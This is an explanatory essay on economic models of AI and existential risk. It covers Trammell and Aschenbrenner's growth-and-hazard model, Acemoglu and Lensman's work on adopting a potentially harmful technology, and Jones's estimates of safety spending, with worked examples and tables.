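In Jones's AI model, the hazard is fixed while AI runs and disappears when society switches it off. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, drop both assumptions. In their model, existing technologies such as nuclear weapons pose some danger, new technologies change it, and society can give up consumption to reduce it. They conclude that faster technological progress usually lowers the chance that humanity ever destroys itself, even if it makes the next few decades more dangerous.

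The starting point is Jones's *Life and Growth* (2016), in which inventors choose between ordinary technology and technology that makes people safer. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains, growth does no harm in that model, but growth and safety compete for inventors. The first draft of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2019) applied the idea to the survival of civilisation. In the early versions, the hazard rose with consumption and fell with spending on "safety goods". The later versions, written with Philip Trammell, make the hazard depend on technology itself and on the share of output given up to reduce it.

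### Less time at each dangerous level

The simplest version leaves out policy. An index A measures the level of technology, and the hazard δ(A) depends only on that level. Each level combines dangers with protections, such as the ability to engineer a virus and the ability to detect one and vaccinate against it. Adding up the hazard over all future time gives the total hazard,

H = ∫ δ(A) dt,

and the chance that humanity never causes its own extinction is e^(−H). This chance is above zero only if H is finite, so the yearly hazard has to fall towards zero, and fast enough. If it stays above any fixed positive level for ever, extinction is certain.

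As long as technology keeps advancing, it passes each level once, so the hazard can also be added up level by level. The time spent at each level is inversely proportional to the speed of progress, dA/dt, which gives

H = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA.

Faster progress shortens the time spent at every level and leaves the danger of each level unchanged, so H falls.

Suppose technology starts at 1 and has to double three times before the world is safe, and the middle stretch is the most dangerous. A doubling takes 35 years at 2% growth and 17 years at 4%.

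| Technology level | Yearly hazard | Total hazard at 2% growth | Total hazard at 4% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.5% | 0.173 | 0.087 |
| 2 to 4 | 2% | 0.693 | 0.347 |
| 4 to 8 | 0.5% | 0.173 | 0.087 |
| Above 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All levels | | 1.04 | 0.52 |
| Chance of survival | | 35% | 59% |

Faster growth lowers the chance of survival at first. The fast-growing society enters the dangerous stretch after 17 years, while the slow one is still at the safer first level. After 35 years, the fast society has a 65% chance of still existing and the slow one 84%. The slow society then has to go through the dangerous stretch too, and takes twice as long to do so. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out in their conference slides (2025) that concern for the short term can therefore be a reason to slow technology down, whereas people who worry about existential risk usually appeal to the long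 term.

The example assumes that the danger eventually ends. If H is infinite, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary burst of progress cannot change that. Nothing so far explains why more advanced technology should ever become safe.

### Why a richer society buys more safety

The full model offers an economic reason. A now also measures the most that people could consume. Society consumes a share x of that amount, so C = Ax, and gives up the rest for safety, by banning dangerous production methods or by paying for protections such as pandemic detection. The hazard is

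δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

where δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall scale.

The exponent α measures how much more dangerous technology becomes as it advances, if society keeps consuming the same share of output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume α is positive, so progress by itself always raises the hazard. The exponent β measures how effectively sacrificing consumption reduces the hazard. They assume β is above 1, so safety spending has diminishing returns. With β = 2, giving up the first 10% of output removes 19% of the original hazard, and giving up the next 10% removes another 17%.

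They also assume that β is larger than α. With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling technology doubles the hazard if x stays the same. If people instead hold consumption constant and put all the new output into safety, x halves. Halving x divides the hazard by four, so the hazard halves overall. When β is no larger than α, putting all new output into safety does not lower the hazard. Catastrophe is then unavoidable at any speed of growth unless consumption shrinks to nothing.

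A planner chooses x at every date to maximise expected discounted utility. Let V be the value of humanity's whole future, discounted for impatience and for the chance of extinction. Giving up 1% of consumption costs 1% of C^(1−γ) in utility. It also lowers the hazard by about β%, which is worth 1% of βδV. Once the planner has begun to pay for safety, she balances the two:

C^(1−γ) = βδV.

While society is poor, extra consumption is worth a lot and the future relatively little, so the left-hand side is larger even when people consume everything. The planner spends nothing on safety, and the hazard rises at the rate αg, where g is now the growth rate of technology. As society gets richer, the future becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption. Eventually the planner starts to give up consumption to pay for safety and, if γ is at least 1, the hazard falls. Economists call such a rise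 and fall a Kuznets curve, after the pattern Simon Kuznets proposed for income inequality. Nancy Stokey found a similar curve for pollution in 1998, using a damage function much like this one.

The hazard also has to fall fast enough, which depends on γ:

| Curvature of utility | Hazard in the long run | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|
| γ above 1 | Falls at a steady rate, g(β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1) | Above zero |
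| γ = 1 | Falls in proportion to 1/t | Zero |
| γ below 1 | Settles at a positive level | Zero |

When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so V does too, and the balancing condition makes the hazard fall as consumption grows. When γ = 1, the hazard still falls towards zero, but only as 1/t, whose sum over all years is infinite, so catastrophe comes eventually. When γ is below 1, people keep valuing extra consumption so highly that the planner never drives the hazard to zero. High curvature, which made Jones's planner reluctant to risk extinction for growth, therefore makes growth safe in the long run. Some of the usual estimates of γ are low enough to make extinction certain in this model.

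Survival is possible however heavily the planner discounts the welfare of distant generations, because even an impatient planner becomes rich enough to want safety. The prospect of faster growth also justifies stricter policy today, because a richer future raises V.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the model with γ = 1.5, ρ = 2%, 2% growth in technology, α = 1 and β = 2. They set today's hazard at 0.1% a year, a figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics, and choose the constants so that the hazard peaks about 25 years from now. The chance of survival from today onward is about 65%. Most of the risk comes after the peak, because in the long run the hazard falls by only 0.4% a year and takes more than 170 years to halve.

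In this simulation, speed helps only a little. A sudden leap to the technology of ten years from now would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, because it skips ten years at a hazard of just over 0.1% a year. Cutting the hazard by a tenth at every future date, with growth unchanged, would raise the chance of survival by about three percentage points. The calibration therefore makes a better case for targeted safety measures that do little to slow general progress than for speed, and the authors recommend such measures.

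The simulated planner also spends nothing on safety until the hazard starts to fall, which is unrealistic. The paper shows that changing the hazard function near x = 1 allows some early spending without affecting the long-run results. According to a summary of his *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that an early version of the model treated consumption as the driver of risk, when technology is the likelier source, and that more safety work may not be enough to contain the risk. The newer hazard function meets the first objection, but it meets the second only by assuming that β is larger than α. This assumption raises a more basic doubt than the lack of early spending, and nobody has measured either exponent for AI.

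### Danger from the step itself

So far, danger has come from having a technology, but it may instead come from developing one, as when a laboratory builds an AI system whose behaviour nobody can predict. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished the two in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *State vs. step risk*, an online encyclopedia entry, defines state risk as the danger of being in a situation, which grows with time spent in it. It defines step risk, also called transition risk, as the danger of moving to a new situation.

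To include transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the hazard by (dA/dt)^ζ. The exponent ζ (zeta) determines how much more dangerous each year becomes when progress speeds up. If policy does not respond, doubling the speed of progress multiplies the total hazard by 2^(ζ−1). With ζ = 0, the model reduces to the earlier one and the total hazard halves. With ζ = 1, speed makes no difference, because each step has the same chance of causing a catastrophe however quickly it follows the last. With ζ = 2, the total hazard doubles, because two experiments run together are more dangerous than the same two run in sequence. If the only risk in the earlier example, where the survival chance was 35%, were transition risk with ζ = 2, raising growth from 2% to 4% would cut that chance to 12.5%.

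Trammell and Aschenbrenner place Jones's models in the ζ = 1 group, including the "Russian roulette" version of *Life and Growth*, in which each new technology could be the fatal one. Slowing down does not reduce total risk in that group, because society still takes every step, but stopping does by avoiding the later steps.

The authors' answer is again that policy responds. Faster development raises the yearly danger, so the planner gives up more consumption for safety. Once she has begun to do so, a brief acceleration lowers total risk if

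ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1).

With β = 2 and γ = 2, the limit is 3 instead of 1. But in the model, one sacrifice can protect against several experiments at once. This assumption fits monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which covers every laboratory in a city, but not safety equipment that each laboratory must buy for itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that the formula exaggerates this advantage, and conclude only that the effect of speed on transition risk is ambiguous.

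When both state and transition hazards exist, an intermediate growth rate may be safest. Suppose the state hazard in the earlier example totals 1.04 at 2% growth, and a transition hazard with ζ = 2 adds 0.26. Doubling growth halves the state hazard and doubles the transition hazard.

| Growth | State hazard | Transition hazard | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.04 | 0.26 | 27% |
| 4% | 0.52 | 0.52 | 35% |
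| 8% | 0.26 | 1.04 | 27% |

The latest version of the paper concentrates on this safest growth rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write that it is "typically positive and may easily be high", and that below it, society doesn't have to choose between consumption and survival. A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, adds that the safest rate can be finite but stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. 2PM infers that slowing down is safer only "under extremely narrow conditions", a stronger claim than the model supports. Growth above the safest rate adds risk, and nobody knows what that rate is for AI.

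### Safety that needs calendar time

The result that faster growth reduces exposure also depends on faster technological growth bringing protections sooner. In a counterexample by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the hazard is A × (1 + t)^(−2), where A is the level of technology and t is time. Technology makes the world more dangerous, while safety improves over time regardless of technology. If technology grows as (1 + t)^k, with k below 1, the total hazard is 1/(1 − k), which rises with k.

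With k = 0.5, the total is 2 and the chance of survival is 14%. With k = 1.5, the total is infinite and extinction is certain. If technology stops at its initial level, the total is 1 and the chance of survival is 37%. Stagnation is the best of these three cases because the world keeps getting safer without further progress.

The paper's reply is that safety policy responds to wealth and danger rather than following a fixed timetable. This is a good answer where money can buy protection quickly, but a weaker one for work that extra money may not speed up much, such as watching how an AI system behaves over several years or negotiating a treaty. The paper also limits its claim to "sector-neutral" acceleration, which brings every technology forward together. Speeding up vaccines and slowing down the tools for engineering pathogens could reduce risk more than changing the pace of everything.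 Similarly, a boom confined to AI capabilities falls outside the main result unless methods for controlling AI improve just as quickly.

### Races and neglected risks

The planner in the model controls the whole world's safety policy. In practice, a country or company that pays for safety shares the benefit with its rivals, which may overtake it. In an online discussion of the early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that fear of being conquered can motivate dangerous spending no matter how rich countries become. *The Economics of p(doom)* similarly says the Kuznets curve may not appear if countries fail to coordinate.

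Suppose, as an extreme case, that nobody ever pays for safety. With α = 1 and today's hazard at 0.1%, catastrophe is then certain at any steady growth rate, but it comes sooner when growth is faster. Humanity has an even chance of lasting 135 years at 2% growth and 84 years at 4%. Faster growth no longer reduces the chance of catastrophe, and it brings the median date forward by about 50 years.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Dividing the same total resources among more companies raises both the overall speed and the risk of doom once AGI arrives. Above a critical market size, companies keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving each company more resources always brings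 AGI sooner, but can raise or lower the risk depending on whether the market is above or below that size. Having more resources therefore doesn't reliably increase safety in a race, although it does for Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft, partly defends the wealth effect. If racing raises consumption, its racers eventually become rich enough to stop, but the outcome is often still inefficient.

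Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that policy failures can weaken or reverse their result. But they argue that policy only has to balance consumption against safety eventually, and that slowing technology lowers total risk only if the failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefit of becoming rich sooner. The model does not show how severe real failures are, because that depends on governments and companies. They also cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that current policy is far from optimal, even for people who discount the future at conventional rates.

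### Stagnation and pauses

If existing technology carries any lasting hazard, permanent stagnation makes catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly hazard might be lower than it is now, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the last century again, and with enough repetitions one of them would presumably go wrong. Growth that fades away too quickly is also fatal. If technology grows only as t^k, survival requires

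k > (β + γ − 1) / ((β − α)(γ − 1)),

which is 5 with the simulation's values. Technology would still have to grow by more than 5% a year after a century, and by more than 0.5% a year after a millennium.

A catastrophe that is certain to happen eventually can still be a long way off, however. A reader in the online discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* objected that if risk is low today and will peak at a very high level, stagnation might be better than growing through that peak. In the authors' simulation, a society that stopped at today's technology would be more likely than a growing one to survive each of the next two centuries. The growing society's chances become better only later, when its hazard has fallen well below today's. The case against stagnation therefore depends on caring about what happens after that, or about the consumption people would lose in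 the meantime.

A temporary pause adds exposure to risk if nothing improves while it lasts. In the simulation, a one-year pause today would add about 0.001 to a remaining total hazard of 0.43. To offset this, work done during that year would have to reduce all later hazards by only about a quarter of 1%. The model can't be used to determine whether a pause would achieve this, because it doesn't include safety research that accumulates over time.

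*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a single AI company that divides its computing power among serving customers, developing more capable AI and safety research. Slowing development adds months of state hazard, the danger from existing systems, and leaves the transition hazard unchanged. During a pause, the transition hazard stops but the state hazard continues. The benefit of slowing or pausing depends on how much protection the extra months of safety research provide.

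In Gan's main scenario, full-speed development takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of control. A regulator wants to keep the hazard below about 1% a month without delaying any stage of development by more than a year, in case a rival catches up. To meet the first limit, the company would have to make its final system about 57 times safer. If it devoted all its computing power to safety, it could halve the hazard every 2.9 months, so this would take at least 17 of the 30 available months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both limits.

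One way to meet both limits is to do safety research first and then follow the original development schedule. Because computing power quadruples each year in the scenario, a company that starts a year late can keep to that schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and spend more of the rest on safety. At the lowest productivity that lets this plan meet both limits, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The 18 months of development and the 75% risk are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan fits the model to judgements like these, then uses it to calculate results such as the 8% risk and the 13% loss to customers. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard.

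## How fast to adopt a technology that might cause disaster

In the models discussed so far, society knows how dangerous AI is. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology when nobody knows whether it is dangerous. Their "disaster" is large-scale harm from misuse, such as disinformation that damages democracy, AI-aided cyberattacks on industry, or mass unemployment. People survive it, and some industries can go back to their old methods.

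If the disaster were extinction, nobody would be left to return to the old technology. Keeping half of the economy off the new one would protect no one, and people would learn of the danger too late to act. The model's advice therefore doesn't apply directly to extinction, and one of its main results reverses.

### Waiting for bad news

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the economy has many sectors, and each can use an old technology or a new one. The old technology is safe, so waiting adds no exposure to existing dangers, unlike in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. The new technology improves faster, at a rate g_N instead of g_O, but with probability π it is harmful. If it is, the harm appears at a random date, with a chance of λ per year, and from then on every sector using it causes yearly damage worth D times the sector's output. Such a sector should then switch back, but with probability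 η it can't. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools, for example, may be unable to remove AI chatbots even after learning that they harm pupils.

Every year without a disaster makes the technology look safer. In the paper's numerical example, π starts at 20% and λ is 5% a year. Out of 100 equally likely worlds, 20 would have a harmful technology, and the harm would appear in about 13 of those within 20 years. If nothing has happened by then, the real world is one of the remaining 7 or one of the 80 harmless ones, so π has fallen to about 8% (7 out of 87).

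Let O and N be a sector's yearly output with the old and new technology. The sector should use the new one when

N − O > πλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (D − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left-hand side is this year's gain in output. On the right, πλη is the yearly chance that a disaster strikes and traps the sector. The bracketed term is a trapped sector's loss, which is all its future output from the old technology plus all future damage beyond what the new technology produces. People in the model are risk-neutral (γ = 0), so the planner can add up discounted gains and losses.

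In this example, a sector has D = 2, and all amounts are relative to an old-technology output of 100. Acemoglu and Lensman set ρ at 4%, g_O at 2% and η at 50%, and assume the two technologies start out equally productive. If g_N is 2.6%, the new technology produces 113 after 20 years, a gain of 13 a year. A trapped sector would lose 5,000 in future output and suffer about 8,050 in net damage. The chance of being trapped is 0.21% a year, so the expected loss is about 27 a year and the sector should wait. After 30 years without a disaster, the gain is 20 and the expected loss is 18, so the sector should switch.

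In the example, D is spread evenly from 1 to 5 across sectors, and the least harmful sectors adopt the technology first. Applying the rule each year gives the following path.

| Years without disaster | Chance that the technology is harmful | Best share of sectors using it, g_N = 2.6% | Best share, g_N = 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
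| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption speeds up because expected damage is proportional to both π and D. Once π is small, it halves about every 14 years, and each halving at least doubles the largest net damage, D − 1, that the planner will risk. Raising this limit from 1 to 2 adds another quarter of the sectors to those that can adopt, and raising it from 2 to 4 adds another half.

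The decades in the table depend on rough inputs. Acemoglu and Lensman took the two growth rates from a forecast of automation's effects and set the initial 20% at twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. They chose the range of damages for illustration, and it describes a very severe disaster. If it struck after full adoption, half of the sectors would be trapped with damage averaging three times their output, and the total harm would exceed everything the economy produces.

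### Why a faster-growing technology can call for slower adoption

Full adoption takes about 43 years when the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and 59 years when it grows at 3.8%. Faster growth delays adoption because it can raise the expected loss from switching by more than the gain. In the sector with D = 2, after 30 years, the gain is 72 at the higher rate and 20 at the lower, while the expected loss is 120 and 18. The damage grows with the technology and continues forever in a trapped sector. At a discount rate of 4%, damage that grows at 3.8% a year hardly shrinks in present value, so the total is very large.

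When growth is fast, waiting a few years also gives up relatively little, because nearly all the benefits of the technology, if it turns out to be safe, lie in the distant future. As g_N approaches ρ, the best share of sectors using the technology at any given date falls to zero.

This doesn't hold at the start. The first sectors should adopt the faster technology after about nine years, compared with 18 for the slower one, because it becomes much more productive and the damage in those sectors only just cancels their output. Total adoption of the faster technology falls behind that of the slower one after about 22 years.

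The result depends heavily on how damage grows as the technology improves. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman hold damage constant, and faster growth then makes faster adoption optimal. The same is true in sectors where damage is smaller than output. They argue that the assumption of growing damage fits AI better because disinformation, for example, does more harm when the system that produces it writes better.

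The assumption that damage grows as the technology improves doesn't suit extinction, which can't get worse. Suppose instead that a harmful technology kills everyone if anybody is using it when the danger appears, and that otherwise people discover the danger without being hurt. Suppose also that a year of life is always worth six times old-technology consumption, as in Jones's calibration. The loss from extinction is then 300 times old-technology output, however fast the new technology grows. With the paper's other numbers, adoption should begin after 48 years if g_N is 2.6%, but after only 31 years if it is 3.8%. The faster-growing technology should now be adopted sooner, which agrees with Jones's finding that faster growth justifies more extinction risk. Adoption also stops being gradual, because once one sector's use puts everyone in danger, use by other sectors adds no further risk.

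The model can't represent the growth rates in the more dramatic AI forecasts. It requires g_N to stay below ρ forever, because otherwise the future would be infinitely valuable. At a discount rate of 4%, this rules out permanent growth of 10% or 30%.

### Why firms adopt too early, and what might slow them down

A firm in the model keeps all the output from the new technology but bears only part of the damage, so it follows the planner's rule with a smaller D and switches sooner. In the paper's example, the firm bears damage equal to the square root of D, so a firm that does damage worth four times its output bears half of it. Firms complete the switch after about 31 years at the lower growth rate and 40 at the higher one, compared with 43 and 59 for the planner. After 30 years at the lower rate, firms have switched in 92% of sectors, compared with 29% under the planner.

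Companies may also adopt the technology in the wrong order. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies, which would then be among the first to adopt AI.

A tax can correct both problems if the government sets a separate rate for each sector, equal to the expected damage that firms there ignore. At the lower growth rate, the tax on the firm with D = 4 falls from 30% of output after 20 years to 12% after 40, because the chance of disaster has fallen. At the higher growth rate, the tax after 20 years is more than twice the firm's output, which amounts to a ban.

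Setting these rates requires detailed knowledge of the harm each sector could do. A single tax on every sector is simpler, but it delays adoption without changing the order in which sectors adopt. It can produce the best outcome only if the sectors that do the most harm to society also bear the most harm themselves. If the ranking by harm to society is exactly the reverse of the ranking by harm borne, the best uniform tax keeps every sector on the old technology until a certain date and then lets them all switch together.

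The alternative is to ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leave the others alone. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox, although in financial regulation the term usually means a limited trial. They prove that if firms in every sector ignore some of the damage, a well-chosen ban is better than no regulation, but they don't estimate by how much. When firms would adopt the technology across sectors in the reverse of the best order, the ban does at least as well as any uniform tax. Combining the two is generally better still, because the tax can slow adoption in the sectors that the ban doesn't cover.

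All of these policies act before any disaster. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards works better than advance restrictions in many cases. But the threat of liability can't deter a company from risking extinction, because nobody would be left to sue or to pay.

### When people learn only by using the technology

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which people discover harms only by using the technology.

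Gans's model has two periods. A planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in the first, may learn something, and then chooses again. With learning by doing, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted, so full adoption is certain to reveal it and no adoption reveals nothing. Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4. The planner gives the second period a weight of 0.9, and lab tests detect a harmful technology half of the time. His equations then give these levels of first-period adoption:

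| Source of information | Can adoption be undone? | 20% chance of harm | 27% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either | 100% | 0% |
| Lab tests | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| Lab tests | No | 0% | 0% |
| Real use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Real use | No | 69% | 45% |

At a 27% chance of harm, the expected damage of 1.08 slightly exceeds the benefit, so a planner who could learn nothing would not adopt the technology. If she can learn by using it and can undo adoption, she adopts it fully, accepting a small expected loss now to find out whether AI is worth having later. At these values, she would do so at any chance of harm below 39%. If she can't undo adoption, she still tries the technology in part of the economy.

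Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay corresponds to a setting where the planner learns from lab tests and cannot reverse adoption. At a 20% chance of harm, AI is worth adopting on today's information, but by waiting, the planner might avoid a mistake she could never correct. If she could reverse adoption, the prospect of lab results would give her no reason to wait.

The two papers therefore disagree mainly about what kind of harm AI might do. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as harms that are hard to assess without real use. Gans points out that laboratories can study a technology's direct effects but may miss how millions of people change their behaviour in response. For example, a generative AI tool might demotivate students at first but later help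 them learn better. A pause could teach regulators little about harms like these. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption in a few sectors might provide useful information, but leave this for later research.

### Learning about extinction

No one can undo extinction, so the case for reversible adoption doesn't apply. Learning by doing also fails if the only possible bad news is extinction, because the planner makes later decisions only in worlds where she has survived. Each year of survival makes her more confident that the technology is safe, but she can predict this from the start, so she could write down her entire plan then and never have a reason to change it.

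Information is useful only if it arrives before the catastrophe, from a failed safety test, a contained accident or a lesser harm with the same cause. Extinction is therefore closest to the irreversible case with lab tests, where the models favour delay. But delay helps only if somebody uses the time to run the tests and the tests can reveal a dangerous system. Gans's doubts about laboratories apply here too.

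Releasing a technology on a small scale might reveal effects that laboratory tests cannot. In a newspaper article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) proposes running small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage, instead of pausing. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model such trials and recommend that regulators require one for risky systems, then approve or withdraw the system depending on the results. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real example.

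In their model, taxes on harm don't lead to the right amount of testing, because developers may be more optimistic than the regulator, who can't observe their beliefs. They make an assumption about how much a small trial reveals. In one version of their formula, a release to 1% of users has only a 10% chance of producing any information. When the risk is extinction, the trial must also be small enough to be safe, but a system that could escape its testers' control might be as dangerous with a hundred users as with a million.

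Learning about a technology may also require both using it and waiting, for instance when a side effect appears only years after people adopt it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both and assume that nobody can reverse adoption. Their regulator caps how far a company can scale up the technology in each period, and revises the cap as evidence comes in. This gives the best guaranteed outcome when the regulator doesn't know how the company learns or how much it stands to gain. The regulator can safely let the company stay below the cap, because the company is more willing than society to take risks and will hold back only when it has good reason to be careful.

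Koh and Sanguanmoo consider the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal. That record is good evidence about harms that would have shown up by now, but much weaker evidence about extinction, because if extinction had happened, nobody would be left to look back, and because the danger may come from systems more capable than any yet built.

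## How much to spend on reducing the risk

The models discussed so far concern whether to adopt AI and how fast. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) takes AI's arrival as given and calculates how much a country should spend to make it less dangerous. In most of the cases Jones considers, it should spend at least 1% of GDP a year. Gilson (2026) puts that at more than $310 billion for the United States.

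Jones's reasoning gives good grounds for spending much more than people do now, if the spending reduces the risk. His percentages are much less reliable, because the calibration mixes up years and decades.

### The value of removing a 1% risk

US government agencies value a life at $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, $100,000 comes to nearly 6% of GDP a year, which Jones gives as roughly 5%. Spread over ten years, it comes to nearly 12% a year.

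These figures are the most that people should pay to eliminate the whole risk. A programme that costs this much but removes only half the risk would not be worth the money.

Jones supports the calculation with a comparison to Covid-19. The pandemic killed about 0.3% of Americans, and the country lost nearly 4% of GDP as people stayed at home and businesses closed. Many AI experts put the chance of catastrophe well above 0.3%, so a similar sacrifice might seem reasonable.

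The comparison shows that a rich country can give up a lot of output quickly when people are dying, but it is a weaker guide to how much to spend on reducing AI risk. Nobody chose the 4% by comparing costs and benefits, and Jones says there is little sense that it was the right amount. In an earlier model, Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow found that society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming a death rate of 0.44%. The 0.3% is also the share of people who died despite the precautions, whereas Jones's 1% for AI is the risk before anyone tries to reduce it.

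The lost output was also a one-off. A 1% risk is about three times as large as a 0.3% risk, so treating AI in the same way would mean giving up a total of about 13% of one year's GDP. That is 1.3% a year if the country spreads it over one decade, or 0.7% a year over two decades.

Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, points out that Covid deaths were easy to observe and the cost of preventing them was fairly clear, but that neither is true of AI. He suggests climate change as another comparison, and puts US spending on preventing it at 0.6–1.2%, apparently of GDP.

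### The spending rule

In Jones's model, a catastrophe can happen only once, at the end of a period of five to twenty years. Let y be a person's income over that period, x the amount she spends on safety and c = y − x what she consumes. The catastrophe then kills everyone with probability p(x), which falls as spending rises. If V is the discounted utility of the life that survivors can expect, she chooses x to maximise

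u(y − x) + (1 − p(x)) × V.

Another dollar of safety spending costs her u′(c) in lost consumption. It lowers the risk by −p′(x), which is worth −p′(x)V. She should keep spending until the two are equal:

u′(c) = −p′(x) × V.

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c)c turns this into

x/c = η × p × v.

The left-hand side is the ratio of safety spending to consumption. The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, p is the remaining risk, and v = V/(u′(c)c) is the value of survival relative to consumption over the period.

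The size of the risk therefore matters only in combination with η. If no amount of money can reduce a 20% chance that everyone dies, η is zero and the best amount to spend is also zero. A 1% risk that money can halve justifies a large budget. The earlier condition multiplies V by the slope of p and doesn't include the level of p.

Jones first tries values he considers cautious, setting η at 0.01 and p at 1%. He sets v at 180 because $10 million is about 180 times yearly consumption per person, now $56,000. Multiplying the three gives 1.8%, which he reads as a share of GDP to spend every year.

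However, x and c cover the whole period, while the 180 is measured in single years of consumption. If the period is a decade, a life is worth 18 decades' consumption and the rule gives 0.18% a year. The full calibration has the same mismatch, with much larger effects.

### The baseline, worked through

To get beyond rough values, Jones needs to know how quickly money reduces risk. He assumes that only part of the risk is removable, and that each additional dollar removes less of it than the last. In his baseline the period is ten years, the risk is 1% without any safety spending, and half of that is removable. Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, spending another year's GDP would eliminate half of what was left, and so on. If the country spends a share s of GDP each year for ten years, it spends 10s years' GDP in total, and the risk falls to

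p = 0.5% + 0.5% × 2^(−10s).

The value of a life also needs adjusting because the danger is ten years away. Jones's typical American is 40 and has 40 years left to live, but will have only 30 left when the danger arrives, so the value falls from 180 to 135. Discounting at 1% a year for those ten years reduces it further, to 122.

When s is small, raising it lowers the risk at a rate of 0.005 × 6.93, where 6.93 is ten times the natural logarithm of 2. Multiplied by 122, the benefit is 4.23, and it halves with each further year's GDP that the country spends. Jones sets the cost at u′(c), which is (1 − s)^(−2) when γ = 2 and income is 1. Spending is at its best level when

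4.23 × 2^(−10s) = (1 − s)^(−2).

The solution is s = 15.8%, which matches the paper's table. At that level of spending, the country removes two thirds of the removable risk and reduces total risk to 0.67%.

In dollars, though, this plan costs more than it is worth. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years comes to about 1.6 years' GDP, or $134,000 per person. It cuts the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The same problem appears in the baseline Jones describes in slides from August 2025, where spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, so each person would pay $85,000 for a reduction worth $25,000.

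The equation understates the cost because it counts only one of the ten years in which people give up a share s of their consumption, while it measures the benefit in single years of life. With both sides in years, the cost is 10 × (1 − s)^(−2). Even at s = 0, this is 10, compared with a benefit of 4.23. The first dollar of safety spending buys 42 cents' worth of survival, so on the baseline assumptions the best amount to spend is nothing.

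### Other assumptions about risk and effectiveness

The middle column below gives Jones's results when he changes one assumption at a time. The last column uses the same assumptions with consistent units, and shows how large the initial risk has to be before any spending is worthwhile.

| Scenario | Best share of GDP, according to Jones | Initial risk needed to justify spending, in consistent units |
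|---|---|---|
| Baseline (1% risk) | 15.8% | 2.4% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 2.4% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 2.4% |
| 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 7.3% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 1.0% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% | 1.6% |
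| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 1.9% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 3.9% |
| Descendants count | 29.5% | 0.6% |

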